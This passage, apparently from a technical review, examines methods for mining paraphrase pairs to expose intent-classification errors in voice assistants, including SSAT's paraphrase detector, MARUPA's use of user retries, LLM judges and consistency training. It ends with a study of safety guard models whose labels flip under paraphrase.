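SSAT's detector, like the encoder that Herel and colleagues built, learns from labelled data which differences matter. Le and colleagues define paraphrases by their labels and ignore most of the wording. Their Algorithm 1 goes through an utterance and collects every word that has a slot label, together with the label. It then compares two utterances u and v:

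paraphrase(u, v) = true if y(u) = y(v) and slots(u) = slots(v)

Here y is the correct intent and slots is the list of labelled words. If annotators give "play Thriller" and "could you put Thriller on for me" the same intent and label only "Thriller" in each, the two requests count as paraphrases, even though the rest of the wording differs.

The rule is sometimes too strict. It compares words, not what they refer to, so it rejects "wake me at 7 am" and "wake me at seven in the morning" as paraphrases. It might even reject "Turn off the TV" and "Please turn off the TV now", if annotators labelled "now" as a time. The rule is too loose when neither utterance has any slots, because both lists are then empty and the two count as paraphrases whenever they have the same intent.

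Some data sets have intent labels but no slot labels. For these, Le and colleagues compare only the intents, so any two utterances with the same intent count as paraphrases. This definition is very weak. "Play some jazz" and "put on the new Taylor Swift album" would qualify, as would roughly one in seven randomly chosen pairs in SNIPS.

The weak version is still enough to find errors, because different predictions for u and v can't both be right when y(u) = y(v). But without the slot condition, the generator may learn to replace a request with a different one of the same kind.

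### How the detector learns the rule

Algorithm 1 can't run on live traffic because it needs the correct intent and slots of both utterances. Le and colleagues therefore apply it to labelled data and train a classifier to predict its output from the text alone.

The positive examples are pairs of labelled utterances that satisfy the rule. Some of the negative examples are random pairs with different intents, such as a music request and a restaurant booking, which are easy to tell apart. The rest have different intents but share at least one slot, like "play Thriller" and "add Thriller to my playlist". These are much more useful because they resemble the false candidates that the search returns. Without them, a detector could do well in training by checking whether two utterances mention the same things.

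The paper describes the detector as a fine-tuned BERT model in one place and as mT5, a multilingual version of T5, in another. mT5 probably produced the results, since the paper mentions it alongside the experimental details and explains that it was chosen because the data are in several languages. Le and colleagues trained the detector for five epochs (passes through the training data) and report accuracy above 90% "for both datasets", although the paper uses four datasets. They do not report how many of the test pairs were paraphrases, or how often the detector wrongly accepted or rejected a pair.

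In both kinds of negative example, the two utterances have different intents. The training data, as Le and colleagues describe them, contain no negative pairs with the same intent and different slot values, such as "set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6", even though these are not paraphrases under Algorithm 1. The detector could therefore classify every training pair correctly by checking only whether the intents match, without learning to compare the numbers.

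#### Two examples that break the rule

The paper's examples suggest that this happened. In one, the generator turns the SNIPS request "add this song to blues roots" into "add this tune to my blues playlist", which the target model wrongly classifies as PlayMusic. Le and colleagues say that the variant satisfies the paraphrase constraint, but the original names a playlist called "blues roots" and the variant asks for "my blues playlist". Because these slot values differ, the detector should have rejected the pair under Algorithm 1.

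The other example, "rate this textbook a zero" and "give this textbook a three", also changes a slot value. Le and colleagues list it as successful, which by their description of the method means that the detector accepted the variant. However, they also report a success rate that ignores the detector, so this variant may never have passed. They concede that the variant slightly changes the meaning, but defend it because both requests have the same correct label. This defence applies the weak, label-only definition to a data set that has slot labels.

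Both examples still expose real errors in the classifier, since the correct intent stays the same, but they weaken the claim that SSAT preserves meaning. An operator could fix much of this problem by adding negative pairs with the same intent but different slot values. Labelled data contain many such pairs, and it is easy to make more by swapping one number or song title for another.

### Why 90% accuracy is not enough

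A detector that classifies 90% of pairs correctly can still accept more false paraphrases than true ones. In an illustrative set of 100,000 candidate pairs, 5% are true paraphrases. The detector accepts 90% of the true paraphrases (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of the other pairs (its specificity).

- It accepts 90% of the 5,000 true paraphrases, or 4,500.
- It wrongly accepts 10% of the 95,000 other pairs, or 9,500.

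Of the 14,000 pairs it keeps, only 32% are true paraphrases. This share is the detector's precision. In general, if π is the share of true paraphrases among the candidates,

precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Raising specificity to 99% cuts the false pairs to 950 and lifts precision to about 83%. Raising sensitivity to 99% instead would add 450 true pairs and leave precision at 34%. Because so few of the candidates are true paraphrases, precision depends mostly on how well the detector rejects false ones.

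Accuracy is misleading here because only 5% of the candidate pairs are paraphrases. A detector that rejected every pair would be 95% accurate but find no paraphrases. A test set with equal numbers of paraphrases and other pairs would overstate precision on these candidates, giving 90% for the detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity. If the other pairs were random ones with unrelated intents, the test would also overstate the detector's specificity on close neighbours.

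#### The same drop in semantic caches

Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, compared how models perform on ready-made pairs and on the results of a nearest-neighbour search. A semantic cache has to determine whether "forgot login credentials" can reuse the answer to "how do I reset my password?", which is close to the decision that SSAT's detector makes. They tested models on 74,265 pairs, of which 45% were true matches. First they scored how well each model ranked true matches above false ones. Then they had each model select the best match from 50 retrieved neighbours and averaged its precision over every possible cut-off. The highest possible score on this second measure was 0.81, because some queries have no match.

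Two models trained to classify pairs as matching or not scored 0.82 and 0.75 on the ready-made pairs, but only 0.29 and 0.17 on the retrieved neighbours. The best embedding model scored 0.45 without a second model checking its choices. Training on 38 times as much data did not help. The scoring is somewhat harsh, since only one particular sentence counts as a correct match and another neighbour may have been just as good. The results still raise a concern about SSAT, because its detector also learned from ready-made pairs and then had to judge retrieved ones.

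### The 95% confidence threshold

A detector gives each pair a probability of being a paraphrase, and an operator can require more than 50% before accepting the pair. Le and colleagues set the threshold at 95% when they compared SSAT with other methods, but they do not say whether they used the same threshold to filter the mined pairs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers took 10,000 altered utterances from the German assistant and gradually raised the threshold. The number of successful examples fell for every method, as it had to, because a stricter threshold can only remove examples. SSAT had the most successful examples at every threshold, which is more informative because it means SSAT's lead doesn't depend on one convenient choice of threshold. But the researchers didn't check whether the examples that passed at 95% were better paraphrases than those that passed at 50%, so we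 can't tell from this experiment which threshold is right.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did compare thresholds with human judgements. They asked Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, whether the two sentences in each of 1,379 pairs express the same meaning. People had rated the pairs for similarity from 0 to 5, and Pinneri and Louizos counted a rating of 4 or more as the same meaning, which made about 25% of the pairs true paraphrases. The last column of the table converts their results to a set of candidates in which only 5% are true paraphrases, assuming that the model accepts the same share of false pairs.

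| Confidence required | True paraphrases accepted | Precision in the test | Precision if 5% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 64% | 22% |
| 80% | 34% | 73% | 30% |
| 95% | 15% | 83% | 44% |
| 98% | 7% | 92% | 64% |

At 95% confidence, the model rejects 85% of the true paraphrases, and more than half of the pairs it keeps from the harder set would still be false. Real candidates would probably be even harder, because the search selects them for being close. Pinneri and Louizos accept the low sensitivity because a false pair can confuse a model in training, while a missed pair only makes the training set smaller. That is reasonable for an operator with a lot of traffic, but the missed pairs are unlikely to be a random sample. A detector is usually most confident about plain rewordings, so a high threshold tends to remove unusual phrasings first.

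It is also unclear which pairs in that test are true paraphrases. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) re-examined 338 pairs rated 4 or more, apparently the same ones, and accepted only 109 as paraphrases. The two annotators, one of them an expert in semantics, disagreed on 56 pairs before discussing them. By this stricter standard, some of the pairs that Qwen was marked wrong for rejecting, and some that it was marked right for accepting, were not paraphrases.

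### A detector that learns from the same labels

The target model and SSAT's detector are trained on the same labelled data. Since the detector is trained largely to recognise whether two utterances have the same intent, it is in effect a second intent classifier. SSAT keeps a pair when the target model gives the two utterances different intents but the detector classifies them as the same.

This works only where the two models make different mistakes. Suppose every labelled request containing the word "tune" has the intent PlayMusic. The target model may then misclassify "add this tune to my blues playlist". The detector, trained on the same examples, may classify that request and "add this song to my blues playlist" as having different intents and reject the pair, so the error goes unnoticed. The detector may accept 90% of paraphrases in general but far fewer of those the target model misclassifies,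 which are the only paraphrases among the candidates. In the earlier example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 60% would raise the number of missed pairs from 500 to 2,000. The missed pairs would tend to involve errors caused by gaps in the training data, which an operator has most reason to look for.

Benchmark builders face a related problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) is about tests that check whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. People normally confirm that the intended sentence is the better of the two. If a language model does this instead, and it favours the same sentences as the models under test, it will tend to keep the items that those models get right.

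Training the detector on the target model's labels also has an advantage. The boundaries between an assistant's intents are partly arbitrary. "Play The Hobbit" might be an audiobook request in one assistant and a music request in another. A detector can learn these boundaries from the operator's labels, which a general model of English doesn't have. Sharing labels may also improve specificity, because the detector is likely to separate two requests when the target model correctly does so.

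Le and colleagues did not measure the overlap. If the detector was mT5, it at least had different pre-training from the BERT target model. An operator could reduce the overlap further by training the two models on separate halves of the labelled data, or by adding a filter that was not trained on the labels.

### Other filters

#### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that entail each other mean the same, so a model trained to recognise entailment can detect paraphrases by checking both directions. This check is good at catching added details. "Play jazz in the kitchen" entails "play jazz", but the reverse does not hold, so the pair fails. "Set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6" should fail in both directions.

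Entailment models learn mostly from statements, and it is less clear what it means for one command to entail another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses entailment as a second check, requiring approval from GPT-4.1-mini and then an entailment score above 0.75 in each direction. It reports results only for the two checks combined, so the contribution of the entailment check is unknown.

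#### General paraphrase models

An operator could also use a model trained on public paraphrase data, which would not depend on the target model's labels. Such models often fail on kinds of text they were not trained on. Michail, Clematide and Opitz trained one on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, many of them made by swapping words. It got 15% of pairs wrong on a test of the same kind, but 54% wrong on 338 closely related pairs that they had labelled themselves, which is worse than guessing. It also accepted as paraphrases 47% of a set of pairs that people had rated 3 or less out of 5 for similarity. Training on PAWS teaches a model to notice word order, and this model apparently learned little about other ways similar sentences can differ.

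#### Language models as judges

By 2026, asking a large language model had become a common way to check paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues had five people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions that had passed their filter. They agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the data set. The lowest figure was for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a small change in wording can change the answer. Requiring a second language model to agree raised that figure to about 98%, but reduced the average number of paraphrases left per question from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) uses a similar combination, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges and entailment in both directions.

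These numbers don't carry over to mined pairs. Faghih and colleagues checked paraphrases that a language model had written on request, most of which are correct before any filtering. A detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a precision of 99% when 90% of the candidate pairs are true paraphrases, but only 32% when 5% are. None of these studies tested a judge on close neighbours from the boundary between two classes.

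Other results suggest that judges differ more in what they reject than in what they accept. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-5-mini checked GPT-4o-mini's decisions on generated paraphrases and overturned only 1% to 2% of the acceptances. But by GPT-5-mini's judgement, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly rejected about 9% of good paraphrases on one kind of text and between 36% and 52% on another. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o could usually recognise a good paraphrase but was much less reliable at ranking one above another. Its ratings from 1 to 5 matched people's 83% of the time, but their rank correlation was only 0.45.

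Small changes to the instructions can also change how strict a judge is. When Michail, Clematide and Opitz asked Llama 3 8B whether two sentences were "paraphrases", it wrongly accepted 13% of the dissimilar pairs and missed 9% of a set of simple true paraphrases. When they asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent", it accepted only 2% of the dissimilar pairs but missed 35% of the true paraphrases. The second wording had much the same effect as raising a confidence threshold. Llama 3 8B is now well out of date, and newer models may be less sensitive, but an operator should still test the exact wording.

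The main advantage of judges over a fixed paraphrase model is that they can follow a definition that suits the task. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instructs its judge to check, among other things, whether two questions would have the same correct answer. For an assistant, the instructions could describe each intent and have the judge check separately whether the requests have the same intent and whether every name, number and time matches. A pair with the same intent but different values could then go into the list of classifier errors but not into the generator's training data. SSAT can't make that distinction because it uses a single yes-or-no decision.

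Cost is not much of an obstacle, because only the candidates from the search need judging and a small model may be enough. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters on deciding whether an answer matched a reference. Their accuracy differed by 1.4% on average. The smaller judge was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings, so it would probably discard some of the unusual phrasings that mining is meant to find.

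### Checking the filter on real candidates

Le and colleagues describe filtering as crucial and very hard, and name it as one of the two main limitations of their method. They don't estimate how many of the mined pairs were true paraphrases, though people could do this in a few hours by labelling 200 randomly chosen pairs that the detector accepted. If 83% of those were true paraphrases, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

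It is harder to estimate how many true paraphrases the detector rejected. In the illustrative case with 99% specificity, the detector rejects 94,550 pairs, of which only 500 are true paraphrases, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one. Labelling pairs just below the threshold, or rejected pairs that a second, independent filter accepts, would find more.

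## Working out which of the two predictions is wrong

Anyone who reads "Turn off the TV" (HomeAutomation) and "Please turn off the TV now" (Wikipedia) can see that the Wikipedia label is wrong. SSAT's search and paraphrase detector show only that at least one of the two labels is wrong. Sometimes both are wrong. If the classifier had labelled these requests PlayMusic and Wikipedia, an operator who chose between those labels would pick a wrong one.

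The classifier's confidence doesn't reliably show which prediction is wrong. For example, the classifier might correctly label the first request HomeAutomation with a probability of 60% and wrongly label the second Wikipedia with a probability of 90%. Better evidence has to come from outside the classifier, such as an existing label, a new annotation, or what the user did after the assistant responded. An operator can also train the classifier to treat both requests alike without deciding which prediction is wrong.

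### Starting from a labelled utterance

Le and colleagues train the generator on unlabelled pairs that they mine from traffic, then run it on utterances that people have already labelled. If "add this song to blues roots" has the label AddToPlaylist, a variant with the same meaning should have it too. So if the target model labels the original AddToPlaylist and the variant PlayMusic, its prediction for the variant must be wrong.

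Inheriting labels this way needs no labelled data beyond what the operator already has. But it relies on the paraphrase detector, and because SSAT keeps only the variants that change the prediction, the detector's mistakes make up a larger share of the variants kept than of those accepted. Suppose the detector accepts 1,000 variants, of which 960 have the original intent and 40 have a different one. A classifier that is right 90% of the time misclassifies 96 of the 960 and correctly gives 36 of the other 40 a new label. Of these 132 changed predictions, 36 (27%) would enter the training data with a wrong label, although only 4% of the accepted variants had a different intent. With a classifier that is right 98% of the time, the share would be about two thirds.

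Slot labels are harder to carry over from the original text, because a variant can keep the intent but change a slot value, for example by changing a textbook's rating from zero to three. An operator who retrains a slot model on such variants has to relabel the slots.

An operator could apply the same principle to real traffic by searching it for paraphrases of each labelled utterance and copying its label to them, whatever the classifier predicted. The new examples would then be in users' own words. However, this covers only requests that resemble something in the labelled data, and a request about a new device may have no labelled paraphrase.

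### Asking a person or a language model

An annotator can label any request, including one where both predictions are wrong. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, reports a cost per label of $0.083 for crowd workers and about $0.001 for the language model GPT-5.2. At those rates, labelling both utterances in 10,000 mined pairs would cost about $1,660 with people and $22 with the model. One label per pair would be cheaper, but labelling the utterances separately also checks the paraphrase detector, since two utterances labelled with different intents are not paraphrases for this purpose.

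Labels for a voice assistant probably cost more than labels for hate speech, because an annotator has to know the assistant's intents, and there may be hundreds of them. Park, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* that annotators at Amazon Alexa have to judge whether the user had a bad experience, which component caused it and what the correct interpretation was.

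Even experts often disagree about what a request means. Park and colleagues had 12 trained annotators choose the better of two interpretations of a request. They agreed 80.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of conversations with coding assistants, two annotators independently chose the same intent for 68 of 90 prompts (75.6%), even though they had refined the labelling rules together beforehand. Mined pairs are probably harder to label than average, because many lie near the boundary between two intents.

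Some requests are ambiguous without their context. Park and colleagues give the example of "Play Wings of Fire", from a user who was trying out free content of one media type. Their retrained system chose another media type, probably because similar requests usually meant that one. An annotator who saw only the text could easily make the same mistake.

#### How well language models annotate

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) compared two language models with three human annotators on 30 conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each person 94.2% to 95.4% of the time, about as often as the people agreed with one another. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human majority on 228 of 240 decisions, which is also 95%, but it missed 11 of the 23 labels that the majority had applied. Its overall agreement was high despite these misses because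 most of the 240 decisions were that a label did not apply. An operator should therefore check a language model's accuracy separately for each intent, especially the rare ones.

Human labelling can also be combined with a model's predictions. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual data set for classifying speakers' attributes from text, an expert re-labelled only the examples on which people and a language model disagreed. In some of these, the model's output included a label that the people had overlooked. The researchers hid the model's answers until the annotators had made their first judgement, because seeing a suggested answer can sway people. The same precaution makes sense for mined pairs, because annotators who see "HomeAutomation or Wikipedia?" may not consider that both could be wrong. If the budget covers only some of the pairs, a score such as CAL's can be used to choose which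 ones to label first.

### Using what the user did next

A user who says "Please turn off the TV now" and hears a Wikipedia article will often rephrase the request. If the second attempt works, the system's interpretation of it is probably what the user wanted the first time. *Leveraging User Paraphrasing Behavior In Dialog Systems To Automatically Collect Annotations* (Falke, Boese and colleagues, 2020) describes MARUPA (Mining Annotations from User Paraphrasing), a method based on this idea that was developed at Amazon Alexa.

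In an example from the MARUPA paper, a user says "we decided to listen to the weeknd's blinding lights". The assistant mistakes the artist's name for part of the song title and asks which song the user wants. The user then says "play blinding lights by the weekend", and the music starts. MARUPA copies the intent and slots of the successful request to the failed one, which becomes a new training example.

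For an earlier utterance u and a later utterance v in the same interaction, MARUPA keeps the pair if all of these conditions hold:

- v follows u within a time limit, which was 30 seconds in the experiments.
- The two utterances are not identical.
- A paraphrase detector accepts them as having the same meaning.
- A friction detector classifies u as a failure and v as a success. Friction here means that the assistant misinterpreted the request and did not do what the user wanted.
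- The slot labels of v can transfer to u with an alignment score of at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

MARUPA does not require the two predicted intents to differ. In the example, both intents are PlayMusic, and the error is in the slots. SSAT would discard that pair because its labels match.

#### Training the paraphrase detector on hard negatives

Falke and colleagues define paraphrases much as SSAT does, as utterances with the same intent and slots, but they build the training pairs differently. They give each labelled utterance a signature, which is the set of its intent and slot names, and a carrier phrase, which is its wording with placeholders for the slot values. "Play blinding lights by the weekend" has the signature {PlayMusic, Artist, Song} and the carrier phrase "play $Song by $Artist". To make a positive pair, they put the same song and artist into two carrier phrases with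 that signature, such as "play $Song by $Artist" and "$Artist $Song please".

For a negative pair, they choose a second signature from the 30 closest to the first. They measure closeness by Jaccard distance:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance between two signatures is the share of their combined elements that appear in only one of them. {PlayMusic, Artist, Song} and {PlayMusic, Song, Room} share two of four elements, so their distance is 0.5. (The paper gives 0.33, which doesn't follow from its formula.) Slots that appear in both signatures get the same values, which produces pairs such as "play blinding lights by the weekend" and "play blinding lights in the kitchen". A detector can't reject this pair by comparing intents, because both are PlayMusic. SSAT's negative pairs all have different intents, so MARUPA's data are better for training the detector to notice slots.

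Neither method's negatives include requests that differ only in a slot value, such as "set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6". MARUPA always gives the negative a different signature and copies the values of any shared slots.

The detector, a multilingual BERT model, classified 92% to 95% of test pairs correctly in German, Italian and Hindi. Simple measures of shared wording got only 60% to 68% right, so the negatives were hard to tell from paraphrases by wording alone, as intended. The test pairs came from the same procedure and half of them were paraphrases, so these figures don't measure how well the detector works on users' actual retries.

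#### Detecting failures

The friction detector is a simple linear classifier. Its inputs are the words of the utterance, the predicted intent and slot names, the confidence scores, and the status codes that other parts of the assistant return when they try to carry out the request. The status codes matter most, and removing them lowered the detector's F-score in German from 67.2% to 56.2%. Adding the user's next utterance did not help.

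| Language | Years in use | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 76.9% | 55.2% |
| German | 3 | 76.3% | 60.0% |
| French | 1.5 | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Italian | 1 | 85.5% | 72.5% |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 92.0% | 81.6% |

The detector does worst on the most mature systems, probably because developers fix the most obvious failures first. It also relies on status codes, which suggests that it mainly finds failures the assistant has already recorded in some form. For example, if the assistant plays the wrong album all the way through, the status codes don't show a problem.

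Missed failures cause a second problem, because MARUPA also uses the detector to decide whether the second attempt succeeded. Suppose 50 of 100 second attempts fail. With the German recall of 60%, the detector would miss 20 of those failures. Even if it recognised all 50 successes, it would pass 70 attempts as successful, and 20 of them (29%) would have a wrong interpretation for MARUPA to copy.

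#### Copying the labels and filtering them

Copying the intent is simple, but slot labels belong to individual words, so the words have to be matched first. MARUPA matches each word of the failed utterance to the word with the most similar spelling in the successful one, or leaves it unmatched, and copies the slot labels across. For instance, "blind" matches "blinding", so it is labelled as part of the song title. On 11,000 German pairs, this method got all the slot labels in an utterance right 85.5% of the time. Searching for the best overall alignment raised that to 87.0%, but took 75 seconds instead of 9.

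The alignment score is the average similarity of the matched words, so the minimum of 0.4 also limits how much a user can rephrase. "Could you make it a bit quieter in here" and "turn the volume down" share almost no spelling, so the pair would probably score below the minimum, even though copying the intent needs no alignment.

Finally, MARUPA combines the results from many users. It keeps an utterance only if it occurs at least ten times and gets the same annotation in at least 80% of cases. It also drops any combination of intent and slots for which the new examples increase errors on a development set. These filters remove random mistakes, but not mistakes that the assistant makes consistently.

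#### Results

Falke and colleagues added the new examples to the training data of the production models, about 70,000 in German, 71,000 in Italian and 2,000 in Hindi. The table shows the relative change in the error rate for intents and slots combined, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Times the utterance occurred in the test set | German | Italian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | +0.47% | +0.11% | +0.40% |
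| 2 to 3 | −2.91% | +0.42% | +1.39% |
| 4 to 15 | −1.34% | −0.05% | +0.74% |
| 16 to 127 | 0.00% | −0.96% | +0.85% |
| 128 or more | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All utterances | −0.01% | +0.08% | +0.53% |

Falke and colleagues conclude that MARUPA can improve accuracy on rare utterances, but the evidence is thin. Accuracy improved for German utterances that occurred 2 to 15 times. It fell slightly in all three languages for utterances that occurred only once, which make up 40% of the test set, and it fell in Hindi for every group below 128 occurrences. They attribute the Hindi result to less user data and a less mature model.

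Errors fell by between 73% and 91% on held-out examples that MARUPA had collected. MARUPA also supplied the labels for these examples, so a model that learned its mistakes would have scored well too. The researchers point out that many of the collected utterances are too rare to appear in the main test set, which may miss some of the benefit. If people had labelled a few hundred of the held-out examples, their labels could have shown whether the model had improved or had learned MARUPA's mistakes.

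A simulation on SNIPS gives better evidence about which of two predictions to trust. The researchers kept labels for about 1,300 utterances and turned the rest into pairs of paraphrases, one using a common carrier phrase and the other a rare one. They then compared ways of labelling the rare phrasing in pairs where the friction detector found a failure only for that phrasing. Using the model's own prediction as the label lowered the share of utterances with every intent and slot correct by 1.23 points from a baseline of 56.27%. Using the label from the common phrasing raised the share by 3.07 points.

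Copying the common phrasing's label also beat using the model's own labels when applied to every pair, without the friction detector. Frequency alone may therefore help identify the wrong prediction in mined pairs. If a model misclassifies 5% of common phrasings and 20% of rare ones, and the errors are independent, the rare phrasing is the wrong one in 83% of pairs with exactly one error. However, real phrasings vary more than the researchers' simulated pairs, whose paraphrases were correct by construction.

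#### Extending the labels to other failures

Park and colleagues, also at Alexa, share MARUPA's assumption that the interpretation of a successful rephrasing is correct for the failed request. They used over 8 million pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings to train a model that picks the best interpretation from the assistant's list of candidates, instead of copying the rephrasing's interpretation directly. This model can correct a failed request even if the user never rephrased it.

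Annotators compared 1,000 of the corrected labels with the original ones. The corrected label was better in 399 cases, worse in 77 and about as good in 365. The other 159 cases fell into none of these groups. The results varied widely by type of request. For one group of multimedia requests, 82 of 100 corrected labels were better and 3 were worse, but for device control 9 were better and 14 were worse. The correction also can't help if the right interpretation is missing from the list of candidates.

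After retraining on these labels, the assistant changed its interpretation of fewer than 1% of requests. In a sample of 2,000 changes, 367 improved the interpretation and 196 made it worse. This is a net gain, but more than a third of the changes that made a difference were harmful.

User reactions are harder to use in open-ended chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained language models on what users wrote after an unsatisfactory answer. Using the content of this feedback improved results on a set of short questions but not on a set of longer, more complex ones.

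### Retries that mean something else, and failures without retries

Two similar requests in a row often involve no misclassification. In *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) examined 1,000 pairs of similar consecutive requests to a commercial assistant from Yahoo Japan. In 38.7% of the pairs, the assistant had answered the first request correctly. A user might ask for today's weather and then tomorrow's, or turn the Wi-Fi on and then off. Speech recognition had failed in 31.7% of the pairs, and the language-understanding model in 17.3%. Treating every retry as a classification error would usually be wrong, so MARUPA needs both a paraphrase detector and a friction detector.

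The opposite problem is harder to fix, because users don't always try again after a failure. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) recorded mostly retired people using Alexa at home for four weeks. A separate recorder also captured requests that Alexa missed. After grouping repeated attempts at the same task, the researchers counted 346 distinct errors. Users did not try again after 108 of them. For the other 238, the first retry resolved the error in 107 cases, and the user gave up after it in 43. The sample is small and older people may behave differently from other users, but a method that depends on retries would have had no retry to use for almost a third of these errors.

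Sano and colleagues infer that users tend to give up when the assistant tells them that it can't do something. Unsupported actions caused only 1.4% of the errors in their sample, compared with 14% in an earlier analysis that included errors after which the user didn't try again. If the assistant could have done what a user asked but misread the request, and the user gives up, MARUPA doesn't detect the error.

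In other cases, the user may not have noticed the error. In the home study, participants showed signs of recognising about 80% of the failures that affected the conversation. An error that produces a plausible result, such as an alarm for the wrong day, is probably easier to miss than one that makes the device start reading a Wikipedia article.

Even when users retry, MARUPA may not be able to use what they say. Participants most often tried to recover by repeating themselves, and MARUPA discards identical utterances. Those who rephrased sometimes changed almost everything. One participant tried to stop a medication reminder by saying "I took my medicine", and after two more failures succeeded with "Cancel the alert". The first is the kind of phrasing an assistant should learn, but the two requests share so little wording that the paraphrase detector or the alignment score would probably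 reject the pair. Of the 88 failed reminder requests, 69 came from people trying to stop a ringing reminder, often with phrases such as "Thank you" or "I got it".

SSAT can pair one user's failed request with another user's successful one, even if the first user gave up. An operator could then use friction to decide between the labels. If users often interrupt when the classifier sends requests like "Please turn off the TV now" to Wikipedia, but rarely when it sends "Turn off the TV" to HomeAutomation, the Wikipedia label is probably wrong. But users' reactions would be weak evidence for a phrasing that occurs only once or twice.

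### Training for agreement

Consistency training does not require anyone to decide which prediction is right. It adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the model gives different predictions for two versions of the same text:

loss = error on labelled texts + KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) on unlabelled pairs

Here p(x) and p(x′) are the model's probabilities for the two versions, and KL is the divergence that CAL also uses. The labelled texts are essential because, without them, a model could remove the penalty by giving every request the same answer.

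The penalty can move a pair of predictions in the wrong direction. Suppose the model assigns "Turn off the TV" a probability of 60% for HomeAutomation and 10% for Wikipedia, and assigns "Please turn off the TV now" 5% and 90%. If the penalty moved both predictions to their average, each request would have a probability of 32.5% for HomeAutomation and 50% for Wikipedia. The model would then wrongly label both requests Wikipedia, and SSAT's search would no longer find the pair because the labels would agree.

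#### Unlabelled requests to an assistant

In *Efficient Semi-supervised Consistency Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Leung and Tan tried the method on a Portuguese voice assistant at Amazon. The model had to assign each request to a domain, such as music or shopping. They compared three sources of paired texts. The first was 2.3 million pairs from MARUPA, without the labels. The second was back-translation, which translates a request into another language and back. The third was dropout, which runs the same request through the model twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time.

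When trained on only 2,998 labelled requests, or 0.1% of the available labels, the model with back-translation was 9.1% less accurate than a model trained on all the labels. The model with dropout was 12.3% less accurate, the model with the MARUPA pairs was 22.4% less accurate, and the model without consistency training was 99% less accurate. Comparing against this last model exaggerates the gains from consistency training, because it evidently failed to learn the task. Music accounts for 23% of the test requests, so a program that always answered "music" would have been far more accurate.

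The advantage disappeared quickly as labels were added. On the full test set, ordinary training with 2% of the labels was slightly better than consistency training with dropout (2.4% below the fully trained model, compared with 2.7%). On requests that did not appear in the training data, consistency training still had a clear lead at 2% but had lost it at 5%. An established assistant usually has plenty of labels, so it may gain little from consistency training.

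Real rephrasings did worst, which is surprising because they resemble the pairs that SSAT mines. Leung and Tan do not isolate the cause. MARUPA's pairs contain detection errors and come from failed interactions, while the other two methods used requests from the same source as the labelled training data. The result shows that natural wording is not enough to make a pair valuable, but it doesn't show that real paraphrases are less useful in general.

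#### Six guard models

Pinneri and Louizos applied consistency training to guard models, which are classifiers that label a language model's answers as safe or unsafe. They tested LLaMA Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, each in a larger and a smaller version. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

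They measured such failures with the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. For answers that a guard model confidently rated unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less), the rate was between 36% and 75%, depending on the model. For ambiguous answers it was between 24% and 83%, and for answers confidently rated safe (0.75 or more) it was below 1%.

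To reduce the flips, Pinneri and Louizos calculated one target score for each set of paraphrases and trained the model to give every member that score. They compared the mean of the model's scores, the median, and a "skew-aware" target of their own. The skew-aware method examines how the scores spread out, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

- If a few scores are much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile.
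- If a few scores are much lower than the rest, the target is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, slightly towards "unsafe".

If five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95, the mean is 0.54, which would label all five safe. The median is 0.40, and the skew-aware target is 0.25.

The choice of target made a large difference to accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human safety labels.

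| Target | Change in accuracy, larger models | Change in accuracy, smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.71% | −1.29% |
| Median | −0.60% | −1.46% |
| Skew-aware | +2.75% | +2.36% |

The skew-aware figures are averages of relative changes, so for the larger models +2.75% is a gain of about 1.8 percentage points. Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores up until the models rated almost everything safe.

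With the skew-aware target, a model can also become much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. The smaller ShieldGemma's average flip rate fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy at judging safety rose only from 48.0% to 49.1%, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing on a balanced test.

#### Where the flip rates rose

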